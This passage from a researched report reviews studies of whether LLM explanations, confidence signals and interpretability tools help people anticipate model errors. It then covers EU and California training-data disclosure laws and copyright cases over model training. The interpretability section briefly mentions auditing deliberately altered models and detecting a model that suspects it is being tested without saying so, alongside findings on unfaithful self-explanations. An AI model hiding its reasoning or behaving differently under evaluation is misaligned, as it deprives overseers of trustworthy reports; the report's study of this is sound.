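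The observers in this study were five other language models, and people may benefit less from the same explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Language models doing the same kind of task improved by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points. A model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both had answered.

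Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people understand a model, but their data are better evidence that explanations make people more confident. The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helps only when it states a criterion that also applies to the new question. When it didn't, a persuasive detail sometimes led people to abandon a correct guess.

### What people expect a model to get right

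Most users never test their predictions so carefully. They see a few answers, form an impression, and decide what else to use the model for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show that this can make a more capable model perform worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. The second would do at least as well on any test. But a user who notices that the first can't do calculus will give it only arithmetic and never get a wrong answer. If she sees the second solve a multivariable problem, she may trust it with all three subjects. If she then asks the same number of questions about each, a third of the answers will be wrong.

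To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, and trained a small language model to predict how people's beliefs change. They then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual performance of eight models.

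The result depended on how cautious the user was. For someone who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best, scoring 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the others scored between 0.47 and 0.53. For someone who wants to be 99% sure, GPT-4 narrowly came last, with 0.379 against 0.381 to 0.392 for the others. The researchers attribute this to good answers from a capable model making people too confident about its other answers. In one example, Llama 2 correctly kept track of football players who swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical problem.

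These figures come from predicted beliefs after a single answer, not from what users chose to do, and the models are now old. Lexin Zhou and others also reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger models fail where people do not expect them to.

An explanation could correct such impressions if it conveyed the model's confidence, measured as the probability the model gives its own answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), with 301 people and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Each participant read answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

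A person's estimates are well calibrated if about 80% of the answers she rates at 80% are correct, and likewise for other ratings. To measure how far people fall short of this, the researchers sorted answers into groups by rating and calculated

calibration error = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |average rating − share correct|

Suppose a user rates ten answers at 90% and ten at 60%, and six in each group are right. Her error is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15. She could reduce it to zero by rating every answer at 60%, but her ratings would not help her decide which answers to rely on. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that someone rates a right answer above a wrong one.

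People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60 at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, where guessing would score 0.50. The models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not improve their scores.

Phrases like "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, people's calibration and discrimination were better. The researchers calculated this from existing responses, so it doesn't show how well a system that adjusts its wording would work. The wording also didn't help people choose the right answer themselves, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a layperson which one is right.

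Even a user who knew exactly how confident the model was would still miss many errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models' confidence on realistic factual questions typically scores between 0.70 and 0.85 for how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones. In one of its examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean withholding over half of the correct ones too.

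### Showing people how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at catching its mistakes. Its four experiments involved 3,800 people and used a model far simpler than a language model. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula. The simplest version started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Another version used eight features of the apartment instead of two, but gave almost the same prices. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the price it produced.

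In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what price it would give than the other groups that used a model. The reported test statistics imply a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. But the people who saw the formula followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw only the prices from the eight-feature version. Most participants would have done better to follow the model than to adjust its prices.

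The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. This difference was smaller, about 0.2 standard deviations, but it recurred in a second experiment with lower prices. It disappeared in the third, where people wrote their own estimates before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

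The researchers suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. Anyone who knows the formula can work out that a third bathroom adds $350,000, but they must also notice that this is absurd for a one-bedroom apartment. People with time to study a model can spot such errors. The researchers themselves found the misleading apartments by noticing that the formula overvalued bathrooms.

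For language models, the nearest equivalent to showing the formula is a tool that reads activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help an expert observer, here the model Claude Opus 4.8. They searched mostly real conversations for strange behaviour and changed the prompts to find out what caused it. Google's Gemma 3, for example, misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had inputs called "max" and "min", but its results could be higher than "max". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

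The observer saw the original conversation and had to judge whether a proposed change would make a large difference. It did no better when it could also use sparse autoencoder features, descriptions of activations in ordinary language, or a model trained to answer questions about activations, and neither did two other leading models. The tools' output usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The descriptions in ordinary language stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

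This seriously qualifies the tools' successes in audits of deliberately altered models. Auditors can often detect such alterations because the model's activations contain a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural mistake is usually visible in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also report that Opus could guess the cause in each of four published case studies of the language tool, including the unexpected Russian answers, from a description of the behaviour alone. But their test covers only behaviour that someone can investigate by changing the prompt. The tools may still be useful where nobody can do that, for instance to find out whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down.

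### Explanations and sources

People who can't judge how a model works may still be able to check what it tells them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, along with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. They randomly varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

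| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what warranted trust requires. The first row looks strange because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which made Theta's wrong answers seem more plausible than its right ones.

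The best presentation depends on how accurate the model is. With Theta, people got 52.6% of questions right when they had only sources and 51.5% when they also had explanations. If they behaved the same way with a model that is right 90% of the time, the figures would be about 69% and 74%, because the gain from accepting more right answers would outweigh the harm from accepting more wrong ones. A company could therefore truthfully report that explanations improve its users' results even if they make users worse at noticing errors.

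The sources were real and mostly accurate, so the benefit may not extend to models that invent citations. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Part of that gap may be because more careful people click more.

People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time) than when it didn't (83.3%). One explanation, for example, claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, and only three explanations contained one, so the wrong answers to those questions may have been easier to spot anyway.

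### The model's account of its own reasoning

An explanation like Theta's gives reasons to think an answer is right. It need not describe how the model arrived at the answer, but when Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, many of them thought its explanations did both. Nothing in ordinary training makes a model's explanation of its answer match what happened inside the model. Fine-tuning on human ratings favours explanations that people like, but Chen and colleagues found that convincing explanations were no more precise than others. Better ratings are therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

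Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the real causes of the answer. A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B with the hint and C without it, the hint changed the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Miles Turpin and others reported in 2023 that models often gave other reasons. According to Mayne and colleagues, the test has become less useful because hints change newer models' answers less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine.

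Another approach is to ask a model what would have changed its answer. Suppose a model predicts that a 62-year-old patient has heart disease, and a doctor asks for the smallest change in age that would reverse the prediction. The model might suggest 20, which would reverse the prediction but is too large a change to be useful, or 60, which would not reverse it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found both kinds of failure. The models did not try to predict their own behaviour before replying, and telling them to do so did not help significantly.

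The later results of Mayne and colleagues are more favourable. To test whether a model's explanation contains special information about that model, they replaced it with one that a different model had written for the same answer. Observers did better with the model's own explanation in all five model families compared, but the advantage was small. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of observers' mistakes and the substitutes removed 31.7%, so most of the benefit was available from another model's explanation. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning before they answer, so hidden reasoning can't fully explain it.

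Karvonen and colleagues looked for self-knowledge in another way and found none. They trained two models with 8 billion weights to predict whether changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour. The training worked, but each model learned to predict the other's behaviour just as well from the same examples. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since the models were small and made yes-or-no predictions instead of writing explanations. The researchers also trained models to write explanations, which helped weak observers but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

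A user can often check a model's explanation by changing the detail given as the reason and asking again. If a model's explanation for reducing a dose is the patient's kidney function, a nurse can enter normal kidney values in a new conversation and see whether the dose goes up. If the dose stays the same, something else probably determined it. A rejected loan applicant usually can't do this, because the bank controls the model and gives her only the explanation.

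## Laws that require developers to disclose training data

An author or a loan applicant who gets no useful answer from a company may still be able to sue it. Several recent laws try to make this easier by requiring developers to describe their training data publicly. The aim is legal accountability, meaning that a regulator, a court or an injured person can establish that a developer broke the law and obtain a remedy.

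Salvaggio (2025) argues in *The Black Box Myth* that disclosure doesn't have to wait for interpretability research. Even if nobody can explain how a network uses its weights, people at the company chose which data to collect and how to assess it, and they could tell the public what they chose. He attributes their silence to policy rather than to any mystery in the technology.

### From a published summary to a remedy

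Suppose a novelist suspects that a company trained a model on her books without permission. She has to find out whether it did, identify a legal duty that the company breached, and prove the breach in court. A disclosure law helps mainly with the first step, and only if it requires developers to be specific. A statement that the company used "text from the internet" wouldn't show her whether her books were included. The name of a public data set is much more useful, because she can search the data set for her own sentences.

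Even if the company did use her books, it may not have broken the law. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and courts haven't settled how far this covers AI training. Thirteen bestselling authors knew that Meta had trained on their books without their consent, but a federal judge in California held that this was fair use. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, the writers have asked for permission to appeal and point out that rulings on the question already differ.

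Developers rely on an exception for data mining in EU copyright law, but it doesn't apply if the copyright owner has reserved their rights, for instance with a machine-readable notice on their website. Whether the copying was lawful can therefore depend on when it happened. If a novelist added such a notice in March 2024, and the developer reports that it crawled the web from January 2022 to December 2024, she can't tell whether it copied her pages before or after she added the notice.

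A judge can also dismiss a claim long before trial. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed an artist's claim that Meta removed copyright information from art used for training, but gave the artist a chance to fix the problems. If the novelist wins, the court will most likely award her money, because retraining is the only sure way to remove her books from the finished model.

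### What an EU summary contains

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The duty covers open-source models too. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a form for developers. The form is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights while protecting trade secrets, so the level of detail varies with the source of the data.

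| Source of the data | What the summary must include |
|---|---|
| Public data sets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the others |
| Collections licensed from rights holders | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video |
| Other private collections | Names if these are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the developer crawled | Names of the crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the largest 10% of domain names |
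| Users of the developer's services | Whether it used their data, and from which services |
| Text or images that AI models generated | Names of the models, or a description if they are not on the market |

Developers must also describe how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. They are allowed to say little about licensed collections because the rights holders signed the contracts and already know what they licensed. They don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources, and they give the total amount of data only within very broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which would cover both Olmo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens and a data set a thousand times smaller. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for choosing these ranges over the precise figures the organisation had proposed.

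The rules for public data sets could let a developer leave out the information the novelist is looking for. A developer has to name a public data set only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same kind that the developer used. If the developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it has to name only data sets with more than 300 billion tokens. A pirated collection of 200,000 novels with 130,000 tokens each has 26 billion tokens, so the developer could cover it with a general description in the summary.

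The list of websites is also incomplete. If the developer crawled 2 million sites, it must list only the 200,000 that supplied the most content. A large pirate library might be among them, but the novelist's own site, with a few sample chapters, would not. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used material from an unlisted site, but this is voluntary.

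The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used a particular work. The novelist therefore has to rely on the developer's own account, though the developer could be fined if that account is false.

### What enforcement has achieved so far

The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). EU legislators postponed other parts of the AI Act in 2026, including the rules for high-risk systems, but *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* (IP and Legal Filings) reports that they kept the August date for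 this duty despite industry requests for more time.

On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then and now expects developers to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Any person or organisation may complain, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The novelist could therefore report a missing summary without first proving that the company had used her books.

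The prospect of fines seems to have had some effect. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* earlier found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. All three had published at least one by 7 August, when AIAL, a research group in Dublin, released its count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

The group graded 38 of the 39 summaries it found. Most got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. These grades depend on how strictly one reads the law, and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) proposes a framework for assigning them. Regardless of how the summaries are graded, none of the developers had provided the list of crawled websites that the form asks for.

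Other entries are too vague to follow up. Most developers say they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. Each version contains different pages, so a novelist can't look up whether her pages were included. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did. In their summaries, none of the developers mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

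The figure of 20 missing summaries is an estimate. For example, AIAL counted the summary for GPT-5.6 Sol as missing, but OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna and might not have to publish another if Sol is a modified version of Luna. The gap is clearer for Chinese developers, since AIAL found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights but had not filled in the form.

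### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, has been in force since January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that Californians can use, including those released since 2022, and has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that developers must address in a "high-level summary". Developers must give the sources or owners of their data sets and the number of data points, and say whether they bought or licensed the data, when they collected it, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material.

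Developers can answer truthfully on several of these topics without helping the novelist. Nearly every large collection of web pages contains copyrighted text, so she learns nothing new when a developer confirms that its data does too. In its disclosure, OpenAI covered its systems together and named only broad sources, such as public material, partner data, user data and synthetic data. It also said that it began collecting data around 2018. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also named only broad groups of sources.

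The law sets no penalty of its own. California would probably enforce it through the state's general law against unfair competition, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. A private person can generally sue under the unfair competition law only if she has lost money or property, which would be hard for the novelist to show if all she has is a vague summary.

### xAI's constitutional challenge

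xAI sued to stop the law three days before it took effect, and published its short disclosure the next day. The company's main arguments are in xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Developers spend a lot of money looking for good data, especially from sources their competitors don't use, and a public description would give those competitors a "roadmap". The company says the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague for anyone to know how much detail is enough. Developers would therefore disclose too much in order to be safe.

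It also argues that consumers care far more about how a model performs than about the data behind it. This claim is close to the view that a good record of behaviour is enough for trust. It may well be true of most people choosing a chatbot, but it doesn't answer the novelist's question.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that data sets could in principle be trade secrets, but said xAI had described the industry in general terms. It had not claimed that its own data sets were unique or unusually large, or that it had a distinctive way of cleaning them. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals". In response to the argument that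 the law was vague, the judge pointed out that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

The free speech argument came closest to succeeding. American courts are usually very strict with laws that force a company to make public statements, but less strict when those statements are commercial speech, such as information about a product. Judge Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI systems. He therefore applied the more lenient test and found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough to suspend the law.

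xAI appealed, and the court of appeals heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. The appeal is only about whether to suspend it, and the constitutional questions will still be open afterwards. California told the court that the law requires "important factual information" for consumers, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, supports the state. It argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large companies control what the public can learn about these systems, and that the law doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

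California has to argue that the summaries are general enough to reveal no trade secrets but specific enough to help people choose a model. A summary can be both. For example, saying that a model learned from medical journals up to 2023 could help a hospital without telling a competitor which journals were used. But demanding much more detail would strengthen xAI's argument, and one of the appeal judges asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end.

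### Safety information under SB 53

Another California law, SB 53, has also applied since January 2026, but it requires disclosures about safety, not data. It covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The biggest of these companies must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills many people. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of these risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by the biggest companies.

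SB 53 is closer to the demand for predictive understanding, because the reports it requires deal with what a model might do. But a developer can comply by describing its tests and their results, without explaining how the model works.

### Secrecy, cost and the risk of lawsuits

Developers' trade-secret argument is stronger than xAI's first attempt suggests. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, Yoo (2024) notes that the US Supreme Court has recognised a right to compensation when the government discloses trade secrets that a company gave it. A law that demanded full data sets might therefore oblige the state to pay for them. Yoo also points out that publishing the data can conflict with copyright, privacy and cybersecurity law. General summaries avoid most of these problems, which is one reason legislators settled for them.

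Cost is a weaker objection to the present laws. Developers need to know roughly where their data came from anyway, if only to avoid training on the same text many times. The EU lets small companies list fewer websites, and lets developers of older models leave gaps if they explain why finding the information would be a disproportionate burden. Neither law requires developers to trace the owner of every page in a data set with trillions of tokens, which would cost far more.

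Lawsuits are probably a bigger deterrent to disclosure, since authors can use what a developer discloses against it. People who think the developer broke the law won't accept this as a reason for secrecy, but while courts disagree about fair use, even a developer that turns out to have acted legally may face years of expensive litigation because it disclosed its data. A vague summary can also cost less than a detailed one. In the EU, a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion can be fined at most €300 million for an inadequate summary, much less than it might have to pay in a single large copyright case.

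### What a list of sources leaves out

Better compliance might still not produce accountability. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that people can learn from a list of sources what is in a data set but not why it is there, so they have no good way to contest the choice. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run their own web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawlers has found that the order of collection can favour older, well-connected English-language sites run by institutions. Readers couldn't see any such bias in a summary that lists only "web pages", and even a full list of domains wouldn't explain how the pages were chosen.

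He adds that people build data sets through trial and error and then describe the result as if they had followed a plan, leaving out the decisions they could have made differently. He compares the current disclosures to theatre, because companies appear to comply without becoming more accountable.

How much a developer's reasons matter depends on the legal claim. A regulator investigating whether a model disadvantages speakers of a minority language would want to know if the developer noticed the imbalance in its data and what it did about it. Under American law, a novelist doesn't need to show bad intent to prove that the developer infringed her copyright, but its reasons do affect how much she can recover. A court can normally award up to $30,000 per work in statutory damages, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

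Requiring developers to publish their reasons for choosing their data may not help much, because Orr's criticism would apply to those accounts too. A company's lawyers would write them afterwards, with future lawsuits in mind. Employees' messages and records from the time are the best evidence of why a company chose its data, but companies rarely publish them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares data disclosure with nutrition labels on food and says that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures are effective.

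### Bartz v. Anthropic

Records of this kind were central to *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit that three authors filed in California in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from online libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on the authors' books was fair use, as was scanning books the company had bought, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

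The dispute therefore depended on how Anthropic got its copies. If a scanned paperback and a pirated file contain exactly the same text, training on either one will produce the same weights, apart from the usual random variation. Even the best theory of the model's internals therefore can't show whether anyone paid for the book.

Publishing the training text would not have been enough either. An author could have searched it for her book, but she would have needed provenance records to find out whether the copy was bought or pirated. Some of the pirated copies may not have been in the training data at all, because Anthropic kept books in its library that it had decided not to train on. The EU and California require developers to describe only the data used to make a model, so a complete and honest summary could have left these copies out.

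The settlement covered far fewer books than Anthropic had downloaded, partly because many of the files were duplicates and partly because it excluded books whose copyright was not registered in the United States in time. Because of that exclusion, the novelist might have received nothing even with proof that the company had downloaded a pirated copy of her book.

### Getting the records through discovery

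The authors got this evidence through discovery, not from a public summary. In an American lawsuit, discovery lets each side require the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The court can limit who sees the material, so a company may have to show its opponents' lawyers information it would never publish.

Courts have also applied this to training data. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, another suit by authors, a September 2024 court order let the authors' lawyers and experts inspect OpenAI's training data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access. xAI cites this order to argue that information about data sets is a trade secret. But the order is also evidence that secrecy and accountability are compatible, since the authors' side could examine the data while the public and OpenAI's competitors could not.

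Discovery can reveal much more than the published summaries. The novelist's lawyers could ask for download logs, contracts and internal messages, including employees' discussions of whether to use pirated books. Yoo reports that some scholars want courts to treat algorithms used in criminal cases like any other evidence, so that defendants can subpoena them. He warns that if these algorithms are trade secrets, the government may have to compensate their owners.

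The main drawback is that discovery normally begins only after someone has filed a lawsuit, and a judge will dismiss the suit if the claim isn't plausible. The novelist may therefore need some evidence before she can use discovery to get more. A public summary can help even if it proves very little. If it names a data set known to contain pirated novels, and she finds her own book in that data set, she probably has enough to file a plausible claim and can use discovery to establish the rest. The missing lists of websites and versions of Common Crawl therefore matter more than their small place on the form suggests.

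The TRAIN Act, a bill that US senators introduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners who believe in good faith that a developer used their work subpoena the relevant records without suing first. If the developer refused, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. European courts generally allow less discovery than American ones. An EU directive lets them order a company to produce specified evidence, but only after the claimant presents reasonable evidence of her own. European authors therefore need informative summaries of training data even more than American authors do.

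Discovery is also slow and expensive. Lawyers for news organisations suing OpenAI told a court in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours searching its training data, and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of their work. Few novelists could pay for this alone, although they can share the cost in a class action, as the plaintiffs did in *Bartz*. The lawyers' findings may also stay confidential, especially if the parties settle, so the next author with a similar complaint may have to begin again.

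## What courts need to know about a model

Discovery can give a claimant's lawyers thousands of documents, but which ones matter depends on what the claimant has to prove. In *Bartz*, the decisive question was how Anthropic had obtained its books, and nobody had to explain how the model worked. Download logs would be of little help to a patient suing because she followed a chatbot's bad advice. The table lists the main legal questions and the evidence that helps to answer each.

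| Question | Typical claim | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What went into the model? | The company trained on pirated books | Training data and provenance records |
| What does the model contain? | The weights include a copy of a song | Training data, and tests of what the model can reproduce |
| Why did it give this output? | A bank refused a loan without a proper explanation | Repeated runs with changed inputs, or an account of the model's internals |
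| Was the harm foreseeable? | The company released a dangerous chatbot carelessly | Test results, complaints and internal messages |
| Who must pay? | The developer blames the user or another company | Contracts, and records of who controlled the system |

### Whether the weights contain a copy

If a model's weights contain a copy of a song, a company may infringe copyright by storing or distributing the model, even if no user ever asks for the lyrics. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, but say that courts paid little attention to the model itself until November 2025. Two courts then gave opposite answers, within about a week, on whether a model contains copies.

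The music collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. The court concluded that the models had memorised them, and that both the memorisation and each output repeating the lyrics were reproductions in the legal sense.

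Part of the technical evidence was about probabilities. Mondaq's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement of Song Lyrics Memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities of the tokens in memorised text were often close to 100%. Suppose a model gives each token in a 50-token verse a probability of 0.99, provided that the ones before it were right. The chance that it writes the whole verse correctly is

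0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

For ordinary new text, a typical probability might be 0.144, as in the earlier example of a scaling law. The same calculation then gives about 10⁻⁴², so the model would practically never write the verse by luck. If a simple request is enough to produce it, and the verse was in the training data, the weights must somehow have preserved it. (A tester first has to make sure that the chatbot didn't just look up the lyrics on the web.)

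The training data and the model's behaviour were therefore enough for the court to determine what the model contained, and nobody had to use interpretability methods to locate the verse in its weights.

In the London case, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it couldn't show that any of it took place in the UK. It relied instead on a rule against importing articles whose making in the UK would have infringed copyright. The High Court of England and Wales accepted that an "article" can be intangible, such as a file of weights, but held that an "infringing copy" must be a copy and that the model was not a copy of Getty's photographs. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) summarises the evidence as showing that the weights had never contained or stored Getty's pictures.

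The judgment compared the size of the training data, about 220 terabytes, with that of the weights, 3.44 gigabytes. The data is about 64,000 times larger, so the model can't have kept all of it, but it could have memorised a few pictures and learned only general patterns from the rest. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on 350,000 pictures that appeared especially often in its training data and got it to produce near-copies of roughly a hundred.

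The court never had to decide whether that had happened to any of Getty's pictures. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* points out that Getty argued that the statute didn't require a copy of its works, not that the model was or included one. The two rulings therefore conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich claimant showed that specific works came out of the model, while Getty relied on how the model had been made.

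### Where to draw the line

Lawyers disagree about whether a model's behaviour or what it stores should decide if it is a copy of a work. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) favours behaviour. It argues that a model has memorised a work if a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that work can be reconstructed from the model, and that the model is then a copy under copyright law. Critics reply that the weights contain no stable, identifiable copy, only the results of statistical adjustments, so the idea of a file inside the machine is a misleading metaphor (MediaLaws, *GEMA v OpenAI*).

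The Munich court returned to the question on 31 July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against Suno, whose model generates music. It again found that the model had memorised songs, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", because relatively simple prompts made it reproduce them. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). An MP3 also discards part of the original and contains only numbers from which a program can rebuild an approximation, yet nobody doubts that it is a copy of the song. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that weights are just statistics, but only for memorised songs, because Suno's model can't rebuild most of the music it was trained on.

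A test based on behaviour also needs a threshold. If the probability of each token in the verse were 0.9 instead of 0.99, the whole verse would come out only about once in 200 attempts. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where it is straightforward to extract the work, and call this result unsatisfying as policy. American courts haven't yet had to decide. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these disputes, including Stability AI and Anthropic, though he had no clients in the field by July 2026.)

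The choice of test affects what a developer can do about a memorised song. A filter that blocks the lyrics would stop ChatGPT from displaying them, but the weights would stay the same, so under the Munich court's reasoning they would still contain a copy. If the test is how easily users can extract the lyrics, a good filter might be enough for a closed model. It would do little for an open-weight model, which people can run without the filter.

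The Munich court also had to decide whether the exception for data mining in EU copyright law protected OpenAI. The exception allows people to copy works to extract information from them, and the court held that a model that retains the lyrics goes beyond that. Commentators disagree about whether the exception covers training itself. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reads the ruling as limiting it to the preparation of training data. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) concludes from the full judgment that the exception covers training too, provided that the model doesn't memorise the works. On that reading, whether training was lawful depends partly on its result, which a developer can't know for certain beforehand.

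### The appeals and the first EU case

None of this is settled. The OpenAI case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026. The result will leave some questions open, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. One is whether training a model in the UK on protected works would infringe copyright.

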